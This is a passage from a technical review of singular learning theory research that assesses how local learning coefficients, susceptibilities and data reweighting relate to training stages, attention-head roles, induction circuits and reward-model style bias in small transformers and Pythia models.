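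For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also measured ordinary curvature, using the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, but only one of the four stage boundaries was visible in these measures. The curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again at about step 120,000, while the LLC was falling. This is good evidence that the LLC curve isn't just a copy of the total curvature. But a few very steep directions dominate both Hessian measures, so the LLC estimate could still be responding to curvature in the many less steep directions. Two of the four boundaries, those at 1,000 and 40,000 steps, were clearly visible in the loss.

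### Were the interpretations chosen to fit?

Hoogland and colleagues found the stages first and then searched for changes in the model that coincided with them. The match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because a small transformer changes in many ways early in training, and anyone who tries enough measurements will probably find something that changes during any given stage.

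The stages also cover the whole training run, so every change must fall in one of them. For example, the improvement in in-context learning during LM4 doesn't by itself show that LM4 is a natural unit. A change that begins or ends at a stage boundary is better evidence. The strongest case is step 900, when the language model's predictions came closest to bigram statistics and the model began to use position. The induction circuit fits the boundaries less well, because its wiring began in LM2 and its previous-token heads continued to develop through two stages.

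In the team's favour, the scores for induction heads, in-context learning and connections between heads all come from earlier work and weren't invented for this purpose. The team also reported finding nothing in LM5 or LR5, when it could have kept adding measurements until one of them changed.

A stricter test would be to choose the measurements in advance, find the boundaries in a new kind of model, and check whether the changes cluster around those boundaries more closely than around randomly placed ones. Predicting a change before it happens would be a stronger test still. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a prediction.

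## How do attention heads change across the stages?

Some attention heads do one job early in training and a different one at the end. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, found this in the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5. At step 8,500, the boundary between LM3 and LM4, heads that later belonged to the induction circuit were still helping to predict common short sequences. The evidence comes from ablation, and estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for single heads helped to show where to look.

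Wang and colleagues label each head with its layer and head number, separated by a colon and both counted from zero. The previous-token heads from the last section are 0:1 and 0:4, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7.

### The LLC of a single head

To restrict the LLC to one head, you freeze all the other weights at their checkpoint values and let only the head's own weights vary. Write $v$ for the head's weights, $u$ for the rest, and $(u^*, v^*)$ for the checkpoint. The refined LLC is the exponent $\lambda$ in

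$$\text{volume of } \{v \text{ near } v^* : L(u^*, v) < L(u^*, v^*) + \epsilon\} \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where, as before, a logarithm may also appear. The sampler works as before, except that each step moves only the head's weights.

Refined values don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. Take the earlier example $L = (u+v)^2$ and treat the two weights as two components. With $u$ frozen, the loss is quadratic in $v$, so $v$ has a refined LLC of 1/2, and by symmetry so does $u$. These sum to 1, but the whole model has an LLC of only 1/2, because a change in one weight can offset a change in the other when both are free. For $u^2v^2$ at the origin, the sum is too small instead. With $u$ frozen at zero, $v$ has no effect on the loss, so each component has a refined LLC of 0, while the whole model has an LLC of 1/2. A refined LLC therefore describes a head with the rest of the model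 held fixed.

Wang and colleagues sampled with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$. As with the whole model, the estimates are mainly useful for comparison with each other. The team thinks the order of the heads is right but doesn't claim the values are accurate.

### Changing the data

The other way to refine the LLC is to measure the loss on different data, such as computer code. The result shows how tightly that kind of text constrains the weights of the whole model or of one head.

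Wang and colleagues tried simple stories, Wikipedia text, scientific abstracts, several human languages and code. For the whole model, most of these gave curves like the original one, shifted up or down, and only code looked clearly different. But the fall in LM3 flattened out on many of the datasets, and on the others it came earlier, between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues think slightly different sampler settings caused this more than the data did. If so, a modest change in the settings can move a stage boundary by up to 1,000 steps or remove the fall that defines a stage.

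Changing the data also makes the problem of slopes worse, because a model trained on general text usually isn't at a minimum of its loss on code, even at the end of training. A head could therefore get a low value on code because changing its weights could still lower that loss, not because the weights matter little.

### How the heads got their labels

Wang and colleagues assigned each head a type without using the LLC. They identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads by where they attend. For the other heads they relied on ablation:

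1. Replace the head's output with its average over the dataset.
2. Search 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rises most.
3. Check each of these tokens against four patterns, in order, and assign it to the first that fits. The patterns are induction, brackets, skip n-grams (common sequences with a gap) and n-grams (common sequences without one).
4. Classify the head by the pattern that explains most of its tokens, then inspect the tokens by hand.

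| Type at the end of training | Heads | Typical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Repeated sequences |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Some n-grams, but its role is unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Repeated sequences |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks, "neither ... nor" |
| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Set phrases, dates, prices, "keep ... safe" |

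Some head labels are better supported than others. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5 but only 23% for head 0:7, where Wang and colleagues had to judge many of the remaining tokens by eye.

### Do heads of the same type develop alike?

The heads' refined LLC curves start out similar and then diverge. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the groups matched the head types. In layer 0, the method separated the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads. In layer 1, it separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. With four groups in layer 1, it also put the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 together.

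Randomly shuffling the type labels among the heads would produce a perfect match once in 168 shuffles for layer 0 and once in 28 for layer 1. These odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because the team chose the number of groups by eye. Two of the three other clustering methods divided layer 0 differently when set to produce three groups.

Among the multigram heads, those with a higher final LLC also had more distinct sequences among their 1,000 tokens, with a squared correlation of about 0.8 in each layer. This fits the idea that a head needs more information in its weights to memorise many phrases than to follow a simple rule, but there are only five multigram heads in layer 0 and six in layer 1. The final LLC values also rank the heads in nearly the same order as one form of ablation and the trace of the Hessian. We therefore learn little from the final ranking that we couldn't learn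 from measures that take less compute, and the case for using the refined LLC depends more on the shapes of its curves over training.

Three more training runs gave broadly similar curves. The head groups fitted to the first run mostly carried over, although in one run the current-token head never separated from the others. Two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head. Some runs had no LM3 stage, whereas Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 with all five seeds. The different sampler settings might explain the disagreement. In every run, however, the LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2, so this decline seems more robust than the LM3 stage.

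### Two induction heads with different specialities

At the end of training, heads 1:6 and 1:7 have almost the same refined LLC on general text but different values on code. Variable names and syntax repeat often in code, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on general text, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions held in layer 1, and the increase was much larger for 1:6 than for 1:7.

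This suggested that head 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition that are common in code. To check, the team ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. Those for 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 looked more like ordinary prose. The check is qualitative, but it used a separate method and supported the prediction about function drawn from the refined LLC.

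The two induction heads also formed at different times. On code, the LLC of head 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of head 1:6. To check the timing, the team ablated one head and tracked the in-context learning score, which then depended mostly on the other. Each head's contribution developed at about the time its own LLC peaked. LM4 therefore contains at least two separate events, which the LLC of the whole model doesn't distinguish.

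The comparison with code also identified the induction circuit in Pythia-70M, a public language model with about 70 million parameters. It singled out the model's only previous-token head and, with one exception, the heads that pass the standard attention test for induction.

### Heads that change role

Wang and colleagues suspected that learning complex sequences would displace what the heads had learned about simple ones. They used a trained one-layer transformer as a reference for simple sequences. They then re-estimated each head's LLC, replacing the usual loss with a measure of how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's.

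Early in training, these values were close to the ordinary ones. Around LM3 they began to fall below them, most of all for the induction heads and the heads in layer 0. The team interpreted this as a loss of information about simple sequences, but a steeper slope in the loss could also explain the gap. From LM3 onwards, the two-layer model moves away from the one-layer model, so its loss relative to the one-layer model should develop a steeper slope. That lowers the estimate whether or not the heads have lost information.

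Ablation gives more direct evidence. The team repeated the procedure for labelling heads at step 8,500 and compared the results with those at the end of training, step 50,000. For four heads in layer 0, n-grams made up a much smaller share of the 1,000 most affected tokens at the end:

| Head | Role at the end of training | N-gram share at step 8,500 | N-gram share at step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
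| 0:1 | Previous-token | 53.4% | Under 1% |
| 0:4 | Previous-token | 69.1% | Under 7% |
| 0:5 | Current-token | 63.5% | 42.9% |
| 0:7 | Brackets | 70.1% | 9.9% |

At step 8,500, for example, head 0:7 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation". None of these were among its most affected tokens at the end, at step 50,000. A researcher who labelled heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:7 at step 8,500 would have called all three n-gram heads, but that label would not have described their main role at step 50,000.

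The case is weaker for the other heads. Head 0:5 still had many n-grams among its tokens at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues don't fully understand what it does. They say the induction heads also predicted simple multigrams at step 8,500, but they give detailed examples only from layer 0. The induction heads had already begun to connect to the previous-token heads in LM2. If the claim is right, heads 1:6 and 1:7 were partly connected as induction heads while they were still predicting simple multigrams.

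Two examples show a task moving from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 1:0, which had shown no earlier involvement, had taken this over. Head 0:0 kept only the cases where "ago" completes a word, as in "Santiago". In the second example, head 0:7 at first helped finish "than" after "more", and head 1:1 later took over. These are reorganizations in the strict sense, because the model makes the same prediction with different components.

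The percentages in the table describe the mix of tokens a head affects most, and not the size of the effect. A list of the top 1,000 tokens always contains 1,000 tokens, so an old role can drop off it without disappearing. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss on "transient" by 1 nat at both checkpoints. At step 8,500, this might be enough to make the list. If the head later becomes important for thousands of repeated sequences, with increases of 2 nats each, "transient" drops off the list although the head helps with it as much as ever. (The numbers are invented.)

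This alternative is plausible for heads 0:1 and 0:4. The average damage from ablating them rose during LM4, so a token needed a larger effect to stay on the list. The classification could also exaggerate the change. Whether a token counts as an induction pattern depends partly on where the head attends, and the team tests for induction before n-grams. A token can therefore change class when the head's attention changes, even if the head still helps to predict that token.

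One could test whether head 0:1 lost its old role or gained a second one by fixing a set of n-grams at step 8,500 and measuring how much removing each head raises the loss on them at every later checkpoint. If the increase for 0:1 fell to zero, the head would have lost its old role, and if it stayed the same, the head would have kept that role and added another. This objection applies less to the transfers of "ago" and "than", since new heads clearly became involved.

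It's also possible that the previous-token heads changed role without changing much themselves. Attending to the preceding token is useful for n-grams as well as for induction. For example, "trans" followed by "i" suggests a different continuation from "i" alone. The heads may at first have passed that information straight to the output, and the induction heads may have learned to read it later. Ablating a whole head removes both routes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

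Wang and colleagues compared only two checkpoints, so the table shows that roles changed but not when. The change could have happened during LM4, at the boundary at step 17,000, or gradually through LM5, the long stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

### A circuit for nested brackets

The change in head 0:7's role seems to be part of a larger change. By the end of training, ablating 0:7 damaged many of the same predictions as ablating 1:5, the main bracket head. Wang and colleagues proposed that 0:7 and the other multigram heads in layer 0 had stopped working mainly on their own and had begun to supply information to the multigram heads in layer 1, an arrangement they call the multigram circuit.

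Two further measurements support them. One is the last section's score for connections between heads. The connections between multigram heads in the two layers weakened during LM2 and strengthened together during LM4. Over the same period, the connections from layer 0 multigram heads to the induction heads weakened.

The other is path patching, a form of ablation that tests a single route through the network. The team ablated the multigram heads in layer 0 and recorded the output of 1:5. They then ran the model normally but replaced 1:5's output with the recorded one. Any damage had to come from information 1:5 was no longer receiving.

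On synthetic sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, this began to raise the loss at about the time the team expected the change of role. With plain parentheses, it also raised the loss somewhat during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of training. So 1:5 can close a simple bracket mostly without help but relies on layer 0 for nested ones. The experiment is good evidence that 1:5 works with layer 0 on this task. For the other heads in the proposed circuit, the evidence is mainly the connection scores.

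### Susceptibilities

Data-refined LLCs compare whole datasets. Susceptibilities do something similar for one token at a time. The susceptibility of a component $C$ for a token $y$ after a context $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss $L$ when only the weights of $C$ change, and $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. The covariance is over random perturbations of the weights, and those that raise the loss less are more likely.

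In a simplified example, a head can change in two equally likely ways. One raises the overall loss by 0.1 and the loss on a given token by 0.5, and the other raises them by 0.3 and 1.3. The change that raises the overall loss more also widens the gap between the token's loss increase and the overall increase, from 0.4 to 1.0, so the covariance is positive (0.03) and the susceptibility is −0.03. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head supports the prediction, which *Embryology of a Language Model* calls "expression". If the same two changes moved the loss on the token by +0.1 and −0.1, the susceptibility would be +0.02. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head works against predicting the token, which the paper calls "suppression".

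These names can mislead. Because the formula subtracts the overall loss, a positive value may mean only that a head helps predict this token less than it helps predict the average token. Suppose the two changes raise the loss on the token by 0.05 and 0.15. Damage to the head still makes the token harder to predict, so the head helps, but it helps less than average and the susceptibility is +0.005.

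Apart from a factor of $n\beta$, a head's susceptibility is approximately the rate at which its refined LLC changes as $y$ becomes slightly more common after $x$.

The model has 16 heads, so each token in context gets a list of 16 susceptibilities. In an earlier study summarised in *Embryology of a Language Model*, Garrett Baker and colleagues analysed such lists separately for each layer, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The second component picked out heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0, and 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1. These are the heads of the induction circuit plus the current-token head, 0:5, and the corresponding heads stood out in all four training runs. The method found them without examining attention patterns. But it can't show what 0:5 contributes, since the standard account of induction has no role for a current-token head.

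### Watching the structure form

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same model through four checkpoints, at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. It uses UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to plot tokens with similar susceptibilities close together.

The first principal component, which mostly reflects whether the heads as a whole express or suppress a token, explains 98.81% of the variation at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training. The share left for differences between heads grows about fourfold, from 1.19% to 4.81%, but remains small. The plots are therefore long and thin, and they thicken modestly as the heads specialise.

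Tokens that continue a repeated sequence separate from the others between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads form. Over this period, the second component's share of these tokens' variation rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. Their average susceptibilities begin to change much earlier, around step 2,000. This agrees with the connection scores, which also showed the induction circuit starting in LM2.

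The plots also showed an unexpected structure. By step 9,000, spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces had formed a separate cluster, which later rejoined the rest as a protruding "fin". By the end of training, tokens further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds, so the model seems to distinguish spaces by roughly how many came before. Wang and colleagues had noticed that head 0:0 spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text at step 8,500, which may be related. But the fin involves many heads, and nobody has yet explained its mechanism. It is probably more prominent here than it would be in other models because isolated spaces are common tokens in this model's small vocabulary.

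UMAP can distort distances between far-apart points, and it tends to make data look evenly dense when it isn't. *Embryology of a Language Model* therefore relies only on large features of the plots. For instance, the cluster of spaces stayed separate when the number-of-neighbours setting rose from 45 to 125.

All four plotted checkpoints lie at or near the end of a stage, so the plots show that the model differs from one boundary to another, but not whether it changes faster at some times than at others. The average susceptibilities for each kind of token are more useful for that because they were measured throughout training. They changed rapidly during LM2 and LM3, which include a boundary at step 6,500.

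All four training runs produced similar plots, with the same kinds of token in the same regions, although the heads responsible differed between runs. The overall organisation may therefore be more predictable than the role of any particular head.

### What still needs ablation

Refined LLCs and susceptibilities measure the effect of small changes to a head's weights. They can show that a head matters for a certain kind of text, or that two heads respond alike, but not what information a head carries or which later component uses it. In this model, every label in the table of head types came from attention patterns and ablation, and the best evidence for the multigram circuit came from path patching. No comparable test exists yet for the spacing structure. One could ablate groups of heads and check whether the model gets worse at predicting where a long run of spaces ends.

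Ablation also has limitations. Head 1:6 and the current-token head stand out less clearly in the ablation scores than in the LLC curves. For head 1:3, the damage peaked at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 when the team set its output to zero, but not when they replaced it with the head's average output or its output on another text. A researcher who only set the output to zero might have taken that peak for a change at the boundary.

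## Can changing the data move a stage?

Changing the training data can speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit. It isn't known whether this also moves a stage boundary, because the experiments described here tracked the circuit and not the LLC curve.

Most of the evidence in the last two sections is about timing, which can't show whether the induction heads cause the LLC to rise or something else causes both. An intervention is a better test because researchers can change one thing and compare the result with a prediction.

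### From a wanted change to a set of weights

A susceptibility describes how a component responds when a particular token becomes slightly more common in the data. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) invert this calculation by choosing a change they want inside the model, then working out how to reweight the training data to produce it.

The change is a change in "observables", which are quantities averaged over random perturbations of the weights. One example is the average rise in loss when only one head's weights vary, which is proportional to that head's estimated refined LLC. Let $\chi$ be a table of susceptibilities with one row per observable and one column per training token. If $dh$ lists small changes in the tokens' weights, the observables change (apart from a constant factor) by

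$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Tokens usually far outnumber observables, so many different reweightings have the same effect. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest one, $dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$, where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$.

Suppose there is one observable and three tokens, with susceptibilities of 2, −1 and −1. To raise the observable by 0.6, the formula adds 0.2 to the first token's weight and subtracts 0.1 from each of the others. The total change is $2 \times 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6$.

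With many heads, $\chi$ splits into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern across the heads. If the target is exactly one of the patterns across the heads, the solution is to reweight the data along the data pattern paired with it. A weaker link requires a larger reweighting.

The formula describes small changes to a Bayesian posterior, so Wang and Murfet have to assume that stochastic gradient descent finds solutions the posterior favours. They call this assumption a hypothesis, not a theorem, and count their results as further evidence for it.

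### Speeding up or preventing the induction circuit

Their first test used the two-layer language model from the previous sections and targeted the second principal component of its susceptibilities. This component contrasts the heads in the induction circuit with the other heads, and repeated sequences in the text with word endings.

Wang and Murfet used a model they had already trained to score each training token on this component. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence tend to have strongly negative scores. Wang and Murfet then trained new models, four for each setting, in which tokens scoring below −2 counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. Tokens scoring above 0 kept their normal weight, and those in between got an intermediate one. When tokens below −2 counted 4 times, a token scoring −1 counted 2.5 times.

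| Weight on strongly negative tokens | Induction heads | Variation explained by the second component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier and scored higher | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier and scored higher, often three | 2.16% |

The induction head scores came from the standard attention test, so the result doesn't depend on susceptibilities alone. Wang and Murfet plot the change in timing but don't state it in training steps. The last column shows a large drop when the repeated sequences lose their weight, but no increase when they gain weight. The extra weight seems to have changed when the circuit formed and how many heads took part, but not to have increased the circuit's share of the variation at the end.

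The experiment is good evidence that repeated sequences cause the circuit to form. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect them to need repeated text. A useful comparison would reweight tokens by a simple rule, such as whether the same pair of tokens appeared earlier, and test whether the susceptibility scores work better than that rule.

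Two further experiments show that the formula isn't always necessary, since Wang and Murfet designed both changes to the data by looking at the susceptibility plots. In the first, they replaced long runs of spaces in the training text with single spaces, and the "fin" of space tokens in the plots lost its shape. In the second, they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a new fin formed for the brackets.

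Using the formula also takes a lot of computation. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model once.

### Choosing between two algorithms

The second test is harder to predict by intuition. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are correctly nested. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

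- Nested accepts a string only if every closing parenthesis has an earlier opening one to match.
- Equal-Count accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses.

The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", and the training data contains none of them. Testing a trained model on these strings shows which rule it learned, since only Nested gets them right.

Both rules have the same training loss, so by the free energy argument the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore aimed to change the two LLCs relative to each other. Under simplifying assumptions, the best weight for each string is proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities at the two solutions.

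They measured these differences for 1,024 strings and looked at the most extreme cases. Strings that should raise the LLC of Nested were typically correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, like "(())))". Strings that should raise the LLC of Equal-Count had two extra parentheses of one kind, and the running count of closing parentheses tended to exceed that of opening ones for much of the string. They generated thousands more strings of each type and used them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the training data, rather than applying the calculated weights. They then trained 100 models on each dataset.

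| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy on the strings where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of Nested | Nested rose, Equal-Count barely changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of Equal-Count | Both fell, Nested much more | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as planned, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings also moved the models in the intended direction, but the LLCs didn't change as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula meant for small changes. The gap between the two LLCs still predicted which way the models would shift, but only when measured on the new data.

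A simpler explanation for the same shifts is that training may favour whichever rule handles the added strings more easily, without the LLC playing a causal role. In an "almost equal" string, closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones so far for a long stretch, so a network that checks nesting has many chances to reject it, while a network that counts must detect a difference of two. In an "almost nested" string, the nesting error appears only at the end.

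The results on the original data also conflict with the assumption about gradient descent. According to the main terms of the free energy formula, the odds in favour of the rule with the lower LLC are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ to 1, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in LLC. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 means odds of 200,000 to 1. Yet models trained on the original data learned a mixture of the two rules. Unless the LLCs are almost equal or the smaller terms matter a lot, gradient descent doesn't choose between solutions as decisively as a Bayesian learner would, though it may lean towards the one the posterior favours.

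### Correcting a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a much larger system, a reward model. Reward models score responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. They learn from pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked one as better. The chosen response is often the longer one, so reward models tend to give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted responses.

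The team trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 such pairs. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard ones. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

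The observables were the losses on these three sets. The target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the other two, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The team weighted each training pair by 1 plus a multiple of the value from the formula, then retrained the model with these weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, which separated the benchmark's subject areas.

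| Accuracy (%), mean of five runs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points with the simpler target. The gain was largest for chat, where the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared, and negligible for code. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, so the model depended less on style but did not get better at judging content.

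The closest published method, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while the model runs. Its main version improves accuracy on Hard by up to 10.3 points, and a version that also uses RM-Bench samples improves it by up to 13.2, but these gains come from different reward models. Wang and colleagues also tried reweighting the pairs by length alone. This overcorrected, making accuracy higher on Hard than on Easy, and it reduced performance on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, much more than reweighting by susceptibilities did. The comparison suggests that susceptibilities contain useful information beyond length.

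As a side effect, the simpler target lowered Easy accuracy by 44.1 points on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The team traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The formula had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27. When the team reset their weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points.

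The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points on one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main test, and the team consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither is a fully independent check. The reweighting was also far too strong for the formula to predict the size of its effects, so the formula provided only their direction. More importantly for the study of stages, the observables were benchmark losses. The experiment shows that the method can change a large model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify any circuit or follow one through training.

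### Influence that changes during training

The experiments so far kept the same weights throughout training. If training has stages, the same data should have different effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tested this with Bayesian influence functions, which estimate how giving one sample more weight would change the loss on another. The influence of sample $i$ on sample $j$ is

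$$-\mathrm{Cov}[\ell_i, \ell_j]$$

where $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two samples and the covariance is over the posterior. A negative influence means that more weight on $i$ lowers the loss on $j$, so $i$ helps.

Singular learning theory predicts that influence can change abruptly when the posterior moves from one region of weight space to another. Suppose region $U$ has probability $\pi$ and region $V$ has probability $1-\pi$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average loss on sample $i$ in $U$ minus its average loss in $V$. Relative to the overall average, the loss on $i$ is then $(1-\pi)\Delta_i$ higher in $U$ and $\pi\Delta_i$ lower in $V$. The same holds for $j$. Multiplying the two samples' deviations and averaging over the regions gives

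$$\pi(1-\pi)^2\Delta_i\Delta_j + (1-\pi)\pi^2\Delta_i\Delta_j = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j$$

This is the part of the covariance that comes from the difference between the regions. The rest is the average covariance within each region.

If $\Delta_i = 0.4$ and $\Delta_j = -0.2$, moving to $V$ helps sample $i$ and hurts sample $j$. The between-region term of the covariance is −0.02 at $\pi = 0.5$ and −0.0072 at $\pi = 0.9$. Influence is minus the covariance, so these terms contribute +0.02 and +0.0072 to the influence. More weight on $i$ pushes the posterior towards $V$, which raises the loss on $j$. This effect is strongest when the regions are equally likely.

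This can reverse the sign of the total influence. If the covariance within each region is 0.01, the total is about −0.003 at $\pi = 0.9$ and +0.01 at $\pi = 0.5$. Sample $i$ helps sample $j$ before the transition, hurts $j$ in the middle of it, and helps $j$ again afterwards.

### Dogs and sparrows

Lee and colleagues first looked for such changes in a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network learns broad distinctions first, separating animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it learns to separate animals from plants, more weight on "dog" helps it learn "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when it has to separate mammals from birds, more weight on "dog" makes "sparrow" harder to learn. The influence peaks when the network begins to make the new distinction.

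They checked this by training the network without "dog" and comparing the losses on other items throughout training. The curves resembled the estimated influences. They had chosen the sampler settings that gave the best match, which makes the agreement somewhat less impressive.

They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes through the data, starting at different points in a run of 10,000. Removing "dog" did the most harm to "cat" at around pass 3,000 and the most good at around pass 6,000, close to the extremes of the estimated influence. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier, as expected if the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats. This is direct evidence that the effect of a sample depends on when the network sees it.

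It isn't direct evidence for Bayesian transitions, though. Lee and colleagues also derived similar influence curves from the equations for gradient descent in this network, without using a posterior. Their sampler also starts at one checkpoint and stays nearby, so it may never reach the other region. If it doesn't, the estimate lacks the between-region term, and any peak must have another cause. They acknowledge that the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent remains the main gap in their theory.

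### Reweighting for 500 steps at a time

Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of token in language models. In the public model Pythia-14M, opening and closing brackets had a positive influence on each other very early in training, but this influence soon turned negative. Influence between tokens in repeated sequences began to strengthen around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then weakened.

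The researchers trained their own version of the model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps to see the induction circuit form in more detail. As the induction heads formed, repeated random sequences began to influence each other strongly, while sequences without repetition did not. But the heads' attention scores, the standard test, started to rise slightly before the influence did, so measuring influence did not reveal the circuit any earlier.

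Their experiment most relevant to stages used a transformer with 3 million parameters. They gave tokens in repeated sequences four times their normal weight for 500 steps, and varied when those steps began. Every run had the same initial weights and data order. Without reweighting, induction heads formed at around step 7,000.

Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it had little effect on the timing. In windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it sped up their formation, sometimes to around step 5,000. Extra weight helped most when the influence between repeated tokens, as measured in the unmodified run, was rapidly becoming more negative.

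This result adds to Wang and Murfet's because extra weight throughout training sped up the circuit's formation, while extra weight only at the start delayed it. A model may need to learn simpler statistics first, and emphasizing repetition early may interfere. But Lee and colleagues report only one run per window, and even small disturbances early in training can change what a network learns. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, and upweighting random tokens as a control, would show how much of the effect depends on repetition.

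The change from harmful to helpful also doesn't obviously coincide with a stage boundary. If Lee and colleagues' model developed on a similar schedule to Hoogland and colleagues' language model, its response to repeated text reversed in the middle of LM2.

### Testing the boundaries themselves

Neither Wang and Murfet nor Lee and colleagues report LLC curves for their reweighted language models. Measuring them would test whether the stage boundaries depend on the induction circuit. If the circuit forms 2,000 steps early and the nearby boundaries also come earlier, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. If the boundaries don't move, the match in the original run was probably a coincidence.

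Models trained with no weight on repeated sequences would be an even clearer test, because they formed almost no induction heads. If their LLC still fell and rose as it did in LM3 and LM4, the induction circuit couldn't be the main reason for those stages. Every model's LLC would have to be estimated on the original data, because the LLC depends on the data as well as the model.

Even if a boundary moved with the circuit, this wouldn't show that a change in degeneracy caused the circuit to form. Reweighting the data changes both the gradients that train the network and the shape of the loss around each solution. To separate these effects, researchers would need to construct two datasets that give a solution different LLCs but push the network towards it equally strongly, which would be difficult.

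## Does the coefficient track mechanisms in a larger model?

The evidence so far suggests that the coefficient tracks mechanisms only loosely in larger models. In models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, LLC estimates rise as the models become harder to compress. But in the one detailed comparison with a known circuit, in a model with a billion parameters, the measurements that the LLC estimate depends on mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model. The usual sampler also moved the weights so far that the model's predictions changed completely.

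Both studies use Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes that trained on the same text in the same order.

### Compression as a check on the LLC

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) checks LLC estimates in large transformers, where the true values are unknown, by comparing them with how coarsely one can round a model's weights.

Rounding puts every weight on a grid with some spacing $h$. In a model with $d$ weights, each grid point stands for a cell with a volume of about $h^d$. For rounding to be safe, the cell should fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than $\epsilon$, which has a volume of about $\epsilon^\lambda$. Setting the two volumes equal gives the number of bits needed per weight:

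$$\log_2(1/h) = \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2(1/\epsilon)$$

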